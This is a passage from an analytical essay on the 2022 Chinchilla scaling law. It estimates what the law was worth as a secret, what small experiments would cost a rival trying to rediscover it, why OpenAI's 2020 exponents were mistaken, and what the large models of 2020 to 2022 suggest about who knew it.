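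The holder might not save any money either. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that efficiency gains usually lead companies to spend more on training, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. Similarly, DeepMind used Gopher's budget to train a better model instead of matching Gopher for half the price.

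### The cost of serving the model

A lab pays to train a model once, but it also pays for compute every time someone uses the model. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 560 billion for Gopher and 140 billion for Chinchilla. A model with a quarter of the parameters therefore costs about a quarter as much to run.

Chinchilla also takes up less memory than Gopher. At two bytes per parameter, Gopher occupies 560 gigabytes and Chinchilla 140. The chips DeepMind used for Gopher had 16 gibibytes of memory per core, so holding the parameters alone takes at least 33 cores for Gopher and 9 for Chinchilla. The fourfold saving is only approximate, since real serving costs also depend on the length of the text and how busy the chips are.

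Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher understates the advantage, because Chinchilla performs better. To match it, a rival using the 2020 exponents would need a model with about 620 billion parameters, which would cost nearly nine times as much to run. At the 2020 price per operation, generating a trillion tokens would cost about $2 million with Chinchilla and $18 million with the rival's model. After about 820 billion tokens, the rival's extra spending on serving would exceed its extra spending on training.

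Sardana, Portes and colleagues note in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens a day. At 5 billion tokens a day, the rival would reach that point in five and a half months. For a lab with many users, cheaper serving was probably worth more than cheaper training, but it was worth little to a lab that kept its model for research, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

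Other improvements also lower serving costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score and, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, attributed a roughly threefold fall each year to more efficient algorithms. At that rate, two years of progress would offset a ninefold handicap in serving cost, and about 15 months would offset a fourfold one.

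### Why labs now train past 20 tokens per parameter

The ratio of 20 minimises the cost of training alone. To account for the cost of use as well, Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss a lab wants to reach and then looked for the model that minimises

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. When D_inf is zero, the answer is the 2022 rule. As D_inf grows, the best model gets smaller and its training run gets longer. In one of their examples, a lab wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. It should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which cuts total compute by 28%. They used the printed 2022 constants, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

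The team also trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to see whether such long training still works. Loss kept falling as they added data, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and as far as they tested for the others. But at the extreme ratios it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict.

Developers have greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, or about 290 per parameter for the 7-billion version. Llama 3 used 15 trillion in 2024, or about 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion version. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from 2025, reached 4,500, according to figures in *UberWeb*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these numbers for their leading models, so the known recent ratios mostly come from models with downloadable weights.

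With the corrected constants, the formula gives Qwen3-8B the same loss as a 38-billion-parameter model trained on about 730 billion tokens. Training Qwen3-8B took roughly ten times as much compute as the larger model would need, and probably more, given what Sardana and colleagues found at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. In return, running it takes a little over a fifth of the compute. The savings make up for the extra training compute after about 26 trillion tokens of use, which is a lot for one company but plausible for a model that anyone can download.

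The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less valuable as a secret because a lab that wants cheap serving will exceed it anyway, and may get much of the benefit without knowing the law. For most products, 20 is now closer to a lower limit than a target. In Sardana and colleagues' runs, models trained at 20 or more tokens per parameter learned with similar efficiency for each extra unit of compute, while those below 20 did worse.

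The loss formula has kept more of its value. To decide how far to go past 20 tokens per parameter, a lab has to know how much extra data makes up for a smaller model, and the 2020 rule estimates this poorly at large budgets.

### The data the holder needed

The rule is of little use without enough text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and DeepMind already had more than that. MassiveText, the collection it built for Gopher, held about 2.35 trillion tokens from web pages, books, news and code (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). Gopher was trained on only 12.8% of them.

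Even this collection was barely large enough. DeepMind wanted web pages to make up 45% of Chinchilla's training text, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that the run went through the main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. It used only about a fifth of the news articles and an eighth of the code. The team had tested the rule only on runs that did not repeat their data, so a lab that held the rule but had to repeat text would also have been less sure that it applied.

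Larger budgets make the problem worse. Under the 2022 rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the text required doubles each year. At that rate, DeepMind would have needed more text than all of MassiveText about nine months after Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on Grok 4's compute budget would have about 2 trillion parameters and need about 41 trillion tokens.

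The text also has to be good. Rae and colleagues filtered MassiveText for quality and removed repetition and near-duplicate documents, and successive stages of this process improved their models. A rival that learned the rule but had only 300 billion usable tokens would still need time to build a similar collection. That time would add to DeepMind's lead, though it is hard to say by how much, and this part of the lead would come from the data rather than the secret.

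### Who gains most from a saving that grows with scale

Since the two rules nearly agree at small budgets, a small lab gains little from the better one. A run of 10^21 FLOP cost about $15,000 at the 2020 price. With the corrected constants and the most literal reading of the 2020 rule, switching saves about $4,000 of that. For a run of Chinchilla's size, it saves millions of dollars.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that this is a general pattern. In their reconstruction, most of the measured progress in training efficiency came from the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and the move from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule, and the benefits of both grow with compute. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones. Their experiments used tiny models, so the size of the effect at the frontier is an extrapolation.

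The lead grows as the gain grows. Suppose that a rival starts from Gopher and keeps using the 2020 exponents, while both labs increase their compute 4.1-fold a year. With the corrected constants, and counting compute growth alone, the rival is 8 months behind at first, 12 months behind after one year and 17 after two. To match DeepMind at that stage, it would have to train an 11-trillion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens. A lab would probably question the exponents before going that far, so the later figures are best read as upper limits.

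Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, explains that in a small experiment, careful tuning of an old method can hide the benefit of a new one whose benefit grows with scale. With more compute, the benefit becomes so large that even a clumsy test reveals it. Tillman's example is the transformer, which would beat older network designs by a wide margin today even if someone implemented it badly. By the same logic, the 2022 rule would have become more valuable and easier for rivals to discover every year, which limits how long anyone could have kept it secret.

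Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of an improvement that spreads. Through the "access effect", more developers can afford a given level of performance, and through the "performance effect", every developer gets more from the same budget. The biggest spenders still reach new capabilities first even when everyone has the improvement. If one lab keeps it private, only that lab gets either benefit, and Pilz and colleagues expect such proprietary advances to widen the lead of large developers.

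The secret's value also depends on its holder's starting position. At the combined growth rate of 11.5-fold a year, a 2.5-fold gain moves any lab forward by four or five months. That would take a lab with twice its rival's compute from about three months ahead to eight, and a lab with half its rival's compute from three months behind to one month ahead. Pilz and colleagues point out that where AI models compete directly, as in trading, even a slightly better model can earn much more money. In such a market, the secret would be worth most to a large lab just behind the leader.

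## What it costs a rival to find the law with small training runs

A lab without the 2022 rule could keep using extra compute to make up for not having it, or it could try to find the rule on its own by training models far smaller than Gopher. At the 2020 cloud price of about $15 per 10^18 FLOP, the compute for that search costs about $1.5 million if the lab repeats all of DeepMind's small experiments, or a few thousand dollars if it uses the cheapest methods that later researchers found. But a cheap search can give the wrong answer, as OpenAI's did in 2020.

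### How a fixed-budget sweep works

DeepMind's team estimated the best split in three ways. The easiest to copy is a sweep at fixed compute budgets, also called an IsoFLOP sweep because all the models on one curve use the same number of FLOP. It has five steps:

1. Choose the budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
2. Train models of several sizes at each budget. The size fixes the number of tokens, since D = C/(6N). At 10^21 FLOP, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 167 billion tokens and one with 10 billion gets 17 billion.
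3. Find the lowest point of each curve. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley. At 10^21 FLOP, the corrected constants predict a loss of 2.34 for 1 billion parameters, 2.31 for 2.8 billion and 2.36 for 10 billion. DeepMind's team fitted a parabola to each valley, so the estimated best size could lie between two sizes they had trained.
4. Fit the trend. On logarithmic axes, the best sizes for the nine budgets lie close to a straight line, and its slope is the exponent. DeepMind got 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for tokens.
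5. Extrapolate. At Gopher's budget, 192 times the largest in the sweep, the line gives 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

The slope matters most, because extrapolation magnifies any error in it. When the team refitted the line to random subsets of the data, the middle 80% of the slopes ran from 0.46 to 0.53. Over a 192-fold extrapolation, an error of 0.035 in the slope changes the recommended model size by about 20%, which does little harm. A slope of 0.73 would make the model 3.5 times too large.

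The other two methods needed more runs. In one, the team trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the other, they fitted the loss formula to the results from all 400 or more models.

### What DeepMind spent

The nine budgets add up to 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Training ten models at each budget would take 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 9% of Gopher's compute by DeepMind's count of 5.76 × 10^23, and would cost about $750,000 at the 2020 price. Ten is an assumption, because Hoffmann and colleagues say only that they trained enough model sizes to see a clear minimum at every budget. With seven models per budget, the share would be 6%.

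The two largest budgets account for 78% of the total cost. Without them, a sweep with ten models per budget takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1.9% of Gopher's compute and costs about $160,000. It still covers a hundredfold range of budgets, but extrapolating to Gopher then means scaling up compute by a factor five times larger.

DeepMind's results suggest that a smaller sweep would have been enough. The team repeated the exercise on a public collection of web text and on computer code, using only four budgets, up to 10^21 FLOP. With the same number of models per budget, each repeat would have used a third as much compute as the main sweep. On web text, the exponent for model size was 0.50 and the recommended size for Gopher's budget was 73 billion parameters. On code, they were 0.53 and 59 billion. Either result would have led the team to a model much like Chinchilla.

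*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It puts the experiments for the 2022 rule at 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18% of Gopher's compute. That is too little to include training Chinchilla itself, so the estimate covers the small runs for all three methods. Those runs would cost about $1.5 million at the 2020 price, compared with the roughly $13 million that the rule could save on a single run of Chinchilla's size.

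DeepMind used more compute to find the 2022 rule than went into any earlier innovation in Barnett's catalogue. The experiments behind the original transformer, for example, used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Half of the 36 innovations in the catalogue would each have required no more compute than training GPT-2. A small laboratory could therefore have made many of these discoveries, but it would not have had enough compute to find the 2022 rule the way DeepMind did.

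Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, so researchers probably used more compute than he counts. He also points out that they could often have used less. Later work has shown how much less would have been enough to find the 2022 rule.

### Cheaper ways to the same answer

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), a mostly academic team recovered the 2022 exponents with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Their twelve compute budgets ran from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the largest was less than a hundredth of DeepMind's largest. The final sweep took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, and finding good training settings took another 2.04 × 10^20. Together they used 0.06% of Gopher's compute, or about $5,000 worth at the 2020 price. The exponent for model size was 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on another. On the first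 dataset, the fitted line, extrapolated 23,000-fold in compute, also predicted Chinchilla's size to within 15%.

The whole project used more compute than the final sweep. It took 3.03 × 10^21 FLOP and 22,300 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, with 4 to 32 chips running at a time. The chips averaged about 12% of their peak speed, so a price per FLOP based on a large, efficient run probably understates what small experiments cost. That price also leaves out the researchers' time.

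Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran an even cheaper scaling study in January 2026 using nanochat, his small open codebase for training language models. It took about four hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $100, according to Blockchain News' *Karpathy reveals nanochat scaling law breakthrough*. The chips could have performed at most 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP in that time. Like DeepMind, Karpathy reported equal exponents for model size and data, but he reported a best ratio of about 8 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

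The ratio depends on a model's design and on which parameters one counts. Wang (2026), in *Nanochat*, describes a version of the code in which about 55% of the parameters sit in lookup tables that add no arithmetic. Leaving those out of the count would more than double the ratio. A lab that copied the 8 would also lose very little, because with the corrected constants, training at 8 tokens per parameter on Chinchilla's budget wastes only about 6% of the compute. Knowing that model size and data should grow together is worth much more than knowing the exact ratio.

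| Sweep | Largest budget (FLOP) | Total compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2020 price | Exponent for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, nine budgets | 3 × 10^21 | 5.1 × 10^22 (if ten models each) | $750,000 | 0.49 |
| DeepMind, four budgets, web text | 1 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^22 (if ten models each) | $250,000 | 0.50 |
| Porian and colleagues, with tuning | 2.6 × 10^19 | 3.6 × 10^20 | $5,000 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
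| nanochat | not stated | at most 1.2 × 10^20 | at most $1,700 | about 0.5 |

Part of the saving comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The rate usually climbs from near zero at the start of training and then falls, often along a cosine curve that ends when training does. A model stopped halfway along this curve does worse than one whose schedule was planned for the shorter run, so DeepMind had to train a separate model for every combination of size and length.

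With a constant learning rate, one training run can provide measurements for several data lengths, because its loss at any point is a fair measure of the loss of a run that ends there. This roughly halved the compute Porian and colleagues needed for a sweep, from 2.99 × 10^20 to 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP. Each of their budgets was twice the one before, so separate runs for all the smaller budgets use about as much compute as the runs for the largest. With a constant rate, the longest runs provide most of the measurements for the smaller budgets as they pass through them. The models end up with a higher loss than with a cosine schedule, but the best split of compute between model size and data is nearly the same.

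Other schedules avoid most of that penalty. In one from 2024, as Pearce and Song describe it, the lab keeps the learning rate constant and adds a short decay at each length it wants to measure. All the measurements share the long constant stretch, so only the short decays require extra training.

### What a lab could have done in 2020 and 2021

A lab could have made most of these savings in 2020 by leaving out the largest budgets, keeping the learning rate constant and tuning its settings on small models. It could also have used Nvidia's A100, which was released that year. The H100, the nanochat code and the language-model versions of the newer schedules all came later, but without them the search would still have cost thousands of dollars, not millions.

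A rival lab had no known answer to check its result against. Porian's team knew to look for an exponent near 0.5, and they tuned their models at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had published. They acknowledge that this could have biased the result. They estimate that ideal tuning at every ratio would have moved the exponent by less than 0.032, so the bias was probably small. But their first sweep, which used OpenAI's methods, gave an exponent of about 0.85, and a lab that did not know the 2022 rule might have stopped there.

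Labs had good reason to run such sweeps anyway. Kostov (2026), in *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)*, quotes Karpathy's advice to develop a family of models with compute as the only setting to adjust, because a reliable trend gives a lab confidence before it pays for "the big run". A lab that follows this advice collects much of the data it needs to find the law, provided it tries several model sizes at each compute budget instead of using an existing rule to choose one.

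### Why OpenAI's cheap sweep went wrong

Kaplan and colleagues worked at roughly the same scale as Porian's team, and their results also lay close to straight lines. Researchers have given three explanations for Kaplan's error.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had planned every model's schedule for about 130 billion tokens and used losses from partway through those runs to estimate the final losses of shorter ones. These estimates were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made training on less data look less effective than it was and contributed to OpenAI's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They showed that planning a schedule more than 25% too long clearly harms the final model, but they did not show that it changes the exponent. They also noted that many of OpenAI's models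 had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

Porian and colleagues tested the schedule explanation by reproducing OpenAI's sweep and correcting one thing at a time. The exponent they set out to reproduce was 0.88, which is what Kaplan and colleagues measured directly. The familiar 0.73 is an adjusted figure, from OpenAI's estimate of what smaller batches would have achieved. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

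| Set-up | Exponent for size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets | Fit to a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's methods | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 | 0.999 |
| Count the output layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 | 0.993 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 | 0.998 |
| Tune the settings by model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 | 0.997 |

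The first cause was that OpenAI did not count the parameters in the output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token. This layer can hold most of a small model's parameters but holds only a small share of a large model's. The smallest model in the reproduction had 5.2 million parameters, but only 0.33 million by OpenAI's count. The largest had 902 million, or 826 million by OpenAI's count. A 174-fold increase in size therefore looked like a 2,500-fold increase, which made the best model size appear to grow much too fast.

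The second cause was a warmup that was too long for small models. OpenAI's lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Many small models reached their best point for a given budget before the warmup ended. They needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, so the smallest budgets seemed to require a lot of data. The best number of tokens then barely rose as budgets grew, and nearly all the extra compute seemed to belong in model size. Porian's team fixed this by giving each model a warmup of one token per parameter.

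The third was using the same training settings for all model sizes. With about half a million tokens in every batch, the best models at small budgets got only a few hundred updates. The team ran 642 small training runs to find how batch size and learning rate should change with model size. They also had to adjust the optimiser setting that controls how much it averages over past updates, because the usual value worked badly with small batches.

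Porian and colleagues' evidence against DeepMind's explanation is in the last two rows of the table. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final sweep reached 0.50 with no decay. DeepMind was right that decay makes a better model, since it lowers the loss and the benefit grows with compute, but it has little effect on the best split. Porian and colleagues reject the possible defense that warmup is also part of the schedule, because DeepMind's own demonstration varied only the decay.

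Pearce and Song reached their explanation mainly by algebra, using DeepMind's published results. They start from how many parameters the embeddings add to a model:

total parameters = N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3)

Here N′ is the number of parameters without the embeddings. When N′ is 10 million, the embeddings add another 10 million. At 1 billion they add 5%, and at 100 billion they add 0.2%. Pearce and Song put this relation into DeepMind's loss formula and simulated 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range OpenAI had studied. Leaving out the embeddings, as OpenAI had, they found that the best model size grew with compute with an exponent of 0.78 using the corrected constants, or 0.74 using the original ones, close to the 0.73 of the 2020 rule.

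They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from OpenAI's kind of schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, though Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

Both 2024 teams agree that parameter counting was the largest cause and that decay was not an important one, but they disagree about how much is left to explain. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to counting and small scale together. After tuning their settings, Porian's team got 0.72 only when they restored both the miscount and the long warmup. They argue that Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem and therefore reproduced OpenAI's adjusted exponent instead of the measured 0.88. Pearce and Song regard the two sets of findings as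 complementary, but think they identified the main cause.

Part of the disagreement may come from the range of model sizes. Pearce and Song's simulation includes models with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters, where miscounting has the greatest effect, while Porian's smallest model had 330,000. Porian's experiments are the stronger evidence about training itself because they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's and tuned both the batch size and the learning rate.

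The disagreement affects how much a rival would have had to spend on the search. If Pearce and Song are right, a rival could have corrected the 2020 rule by changing little more than how it counted. If Porian's team are right, a rival that fixed both the count and the warmup would still have got an exponent of 0.60 from a small sweep. Extrapolating that exponent from their largest budget to Chinchilla's would make the recommended model nearly three times too large.

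All these problems shrink as models grow. The output layer becomes a negligible part of the model, any fixed warmup becomes short compared with the run, and the loss depends less on exact settings. A lab could therefore avoid the errors either by training small models very carefully or by paying for larger ones. DeepMind's more expensive sweep protected the lab against mistakes that nobody had identified yet.

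### Why the error is hard to notice

At 10^19 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives an optimal size of about 270 million parameters, and the corrected constants give about 260 million. The predicted losses of these two models differ by less than 0.001. Porian and colleagues estimate the random variation in such losses at about 0.002 on one dataset and 0.01 on the other, so no affordable number of runs at this budget would show that the 2020 rule was wrong.

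The 2020 rule is wrong about how fast the best model size grows with compute. Between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, the best size grows 5.4-fold under that rule and 3.3-fold under the corrected constants. To tell these growth rates apart, a lab has to find the model size with the lowest loss at both budgets, which is hard because loss changes little near the minimum. At 10^19 FLOP, a model 25% too large has a loss only about 0.0035 higher than the best one. Widely spaced budgets help, because a 25% error in one best size changes the estimated growth rate much less over a thousandfold range than over a tenfold one. Adding very small budgets widens the range with the least compute, but the biases are worst at those budgets.

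A scaling law can also fit the data closely and still be wrong. In the reproduction of OpenAI's sweep, the fit that gave the wrong exponent, 0.84, had an R² of 0.999, slightly higher than the fit that gave the right one. OpenAI's researchers ran a follow-up study on several other kinds of data in 2020 and got results close to their adjusted exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues point out that this study had the same miscount and long warmup, so it could not have exposed them.

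A careful researcher might have suspected a mistake, because in the reproduction with OpenAI's methods the best ratio fell from 1,536 tokens per parameter at the smallest budgets to 8 at the largest. Porian's team also found that the lowest loss at each budget followed a predictable curve only after they had tuned the settings. They fitted this curve to small runs, then trained a 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10^19 FLOP, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. A lab could use this check without knowing the right exponent, and the extra run would cost about $1,200 at the 2020 price.

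The most direct test of the 2020 rule is to train two models at a larger budget, one of the size it recommends and one much smaller. Following the most literal reading of the rule gives a predicted loss 0.013 too high at 10^20 FLOP and 0.033 too high at 10^21. DeepMind ran a test like this at 10^21 FLOP. The pair of runs would cost about $29,000, which any lab training a model like GPT-3 could easily have afforded. The test would have shown that the old rule was wrong and in which direction, though it would not have given the lab the new one. The main obstacle was that somebody had to doubt a published result that seemed to be working.

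### How the choice of formula changes the answer

A lab can also collect good data and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In August 2026, Videau and colleagues, at Meta, proposed the "Skaling" law, which adds one exponent to DeepMind's loss formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the 2022 formula. When k is below 1, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data it gets, as in OpenAI's 2020 formula. On the two main datasets, the best fits had k between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula usually predicted the loss of held-out runs more accurately.

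The extra exponent does not change the equation for the best split, but it changes the fitted values of the other constants in that equation. Videau and colleagues report that the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the two formulas differ 100-fold at frontier scale, which would be a serious problem for any lab that relied on the older formula.

Their more detailed results, from 404 published training runs of up to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, support a smaller figure. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the 2022 formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the new one gives 20 to 40, a difference of roughly 10- to 20-fold. By the fitted exponents, the difference grows by only about 1.4 to 1.5 times with each further tenfold increase in compute, so it would reach 100-fold only at compute budgets thousands of times larger.

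In the published runs, the best ratio falls as compute grows, but in Meta's own set of 134 runs it rises, according to the new formula. Videau and colleagues conclude that the interaction between size and data changes the best split at large scale, in a direction that depends on the dataset and the model design. They add that the choice of learning rate and batch size can also shift the apparent best ratio.

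Other sweeps have disagreed for reasons like these. The Chinese lab DeepSeek got an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian's team got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text.

The new formula also allows a sweep that uses less compute. A lab varies the amount of data only for its smallest models and varies model size only in its shortest runs, skipping the compute-heavy combinations of large models and long training. On the published runs, this cut the compute for fitting from 5.0 × 10^22 to 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP with little loss of accuracy. The saving depends on having the right formula. When Videau and colleagues fitted the 2022 formula to the low-compute part of Meta's runs, its average error on the largest held-out models was 14.6%, compared with 1.2% for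 the new formula. A lab that had tried this shortcut in 2021 with the simpler formula could easily have misled itself.

A rival that copied DeepMind's fixed-budget sweep would have been fairly safe from this problem, because that method finds the best model size at each budget from the measured losses, without a loss formula. The choice of formula would also have mattered less on data like DeepMind's. When Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to the reconstructed Chinchilla results, k was 0.77, much closer to 1, and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

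## How long the field kept to the 2020 rule, and who noticed

A few thousand dollars of compute could have corrected the 2020 rule, but no correction appeared in public for 26 months. Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in January 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues published its replacement on 29 March 2022. In between, about ten teams planned language models with more than 100 billion parameters, and most of them had millions of dollars at stake in how they split their compute. Their choices are the best available evidence on how quickly rivals find such a law without help, but this evidence is seriously flawed because a lab that found the law and kept quiet would have left the same public record as a lab that never looked.

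### The large models of 2020 to 2022

Most of the sizes and token counts below come from two lists, one by Hoffmann and colleagues and one in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which explains how BigScience, an open research collaboration, designed its model BLOOM. An asterisk marks a model that started training before DeepMind's paper came out but was released after it.

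| Model | Made public | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei) | April 2021 | 207 billion | 42 billion | 0.2 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | October 2021 | 245 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 |
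| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| LaMDA (Google) | January 2022 | 137 billion | 168 or 432 billion | 1.2 or 3.2 |
| PaLM* (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| OPT-175B* (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| BLOOM* (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |

The two lists give different token counts for LaMDA. Hoffmann and colleagues give 168 billion, while Le Scao and colleagues inferred 432 billion from the compute that Google reported. Even the higher count works out to far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. The ratios show no clear upward trend over the two years.

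Six of the ten token counts lie between 270 and 366 billion, which fits a habit of using roughly the same amount of text better than it fits the 2020 rule. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. By the 2020 exponents, its developers should have raised the token count to about 390 billion, but they used slightly fewer tokens than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

Several labs already had smaller models with nearly the right ratio of training tokens to parameters. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the 13-billion-parameter version got 23 tokens per parameter. BigScience had a test model with the same size and token count, but it averaged only 47.1% on 27 language tasks, while an OpenAI model about half its size scored 49.3%. Le Scao and colleagues blamed the poor quality of their English web text, which is plausible. The result would have given a team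 no reason to suspect that the ratio was a good one.

### PaLM, OPT and BLOOM

Google announced PaLM six days after DeepMind's paper came out. PaLM's main training run took about 64 days, so it must have started by the end of January 2022. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, Alphabet, but either DeepMind's result did not reach the PaLM team in time, or the team heard about it and kept to its plan.

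OPT-175B is weak evidence about what its developers believed. *GPT-Free* reported when the model came out that Meta had designed it to approximate GPT-3, with the same number of parameters. Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, ending almost twelve weeks before DeepMind's paper came out. Meta had collected only about 180 billion tokens, so it had to repeat text to reach GPT-3's 300 billion.

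BLOOM is the most informative of the three because its team ran and published its own scaling study. Training began on 11 March 2022 (BigScience, 2022), 18 days before DeepMind's paper appeared. The run lasted 117 days on a French public supercomputer, with a compute grant worth about €3 million, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*.

Before the run, Le Scao and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their own English-language models. For their budget of 4,500 petaflop/s-days, about 23% more than GPT-3's, the fit gave an optimum of 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter. They had independently measured how to split compute between parameters and tokens, and got the same answer as OpenAI. They later blamed this result on the learning-rate schedule, but Porian and colleagues have since largely ruled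 that out.

BigScience treated 392 billion parameters as an upper limit. It chose a smaller model because it wanted to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens, so that the less common of its 46 languages would get enough text. With that many tokens, its budget allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters.

After reading DeepMind's paper, the team calculated that under the new rule its model would have had about 50 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues wrote that the rule would have been difficult to follow even in hindsight, because good multilingual text was scarce. Their collection held about 341 billion tokens. The team made one change, described in *BLOOM* (2022), the collaboration's paper on the finished model. It trained the model on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which raised the number of tokens per parameter from 1.9 to 2.1.

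On compute alone, the BigScience team should have started again. By the corrected constants, a model that divided its compute better between parameters and data could have matched BLOOM with about two thirds of the compute, and 85% of the run was still to come when DeepMind's paper appeared. But the new model would have needed about 900 billion tokens, more than two and a half passes through the collection. DeepMind had left repeated data to future work, so the team could not have known how much the repetition would hurt. A year later, a group that included several BigScience members found that about four passes do little harm.

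### Signs that others already knew

The best-known sign comes from OpenAI. In September 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions at an online meeting of about 250 people, mostly from the forum LessWrong. *OpenAI*, an article in The Decoder, reported from one attendee's notes that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more compute.

Since C ≈ 6ND, a model of the same size can use more training compute only by training on more tokens. Suppose OpenAI had planned to use ten times GPT-3's compute. Scaling up GPT-3 with the 2020 exponents gives more than 900 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget gives about 160 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens. Altman's description, given six months before DeepMind published the 2022 rule, therefore fits that rule very well.

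It also fits several other plans. According to The Decoder, Altman expected progress to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning. He also said OpenAI was working on making smaller models more efficient, which makes sense for a company that pays to run them for customers. He was partly correcting a rumour, since the head of the chip company Cerebras had told a reporter that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. Some of those present also remembered him talking about models that run for longer on hard questions, which uses compute after training.

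Nobody recorded the meeting, and attendees disagreed about the notes' accuracy. One complained that they turned hedged answers into firm claims, while the note-taker and others thought they were a fair short summary. The notes were taken down at Altman's request, but this is poor evidence that they contained a secret. In *Sam Altman Q and A notes aftermath*, the note-taker says the invitation had not mentioned recordings or notes, and that Altman wanted to talk to the community in an "off the record-ish way". People on that page argue about etiquette, and nobody singles out the remark about GPT-4's size.

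Altman's remark is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had stopped using the 2020 exponents for planning, but much weaker evidence that it had a new law to replace them.

GPT-4's training dates could show whether OpenAI chose the model's size without the help of DeepMind's paper, but only the end date is public. OpenAI has stated that training finished in August 2022, as Robert_AIZI (2023) noted in *GPT-4*. In a comment on that post, the writer Gwern guessed that training took about six months and so began around February, which would mean OpenAI chose the size before the paper came out. But if training took only as long as BLOOM's, it began in April or early May, and OpenAI had time to read the paper and change its plan.

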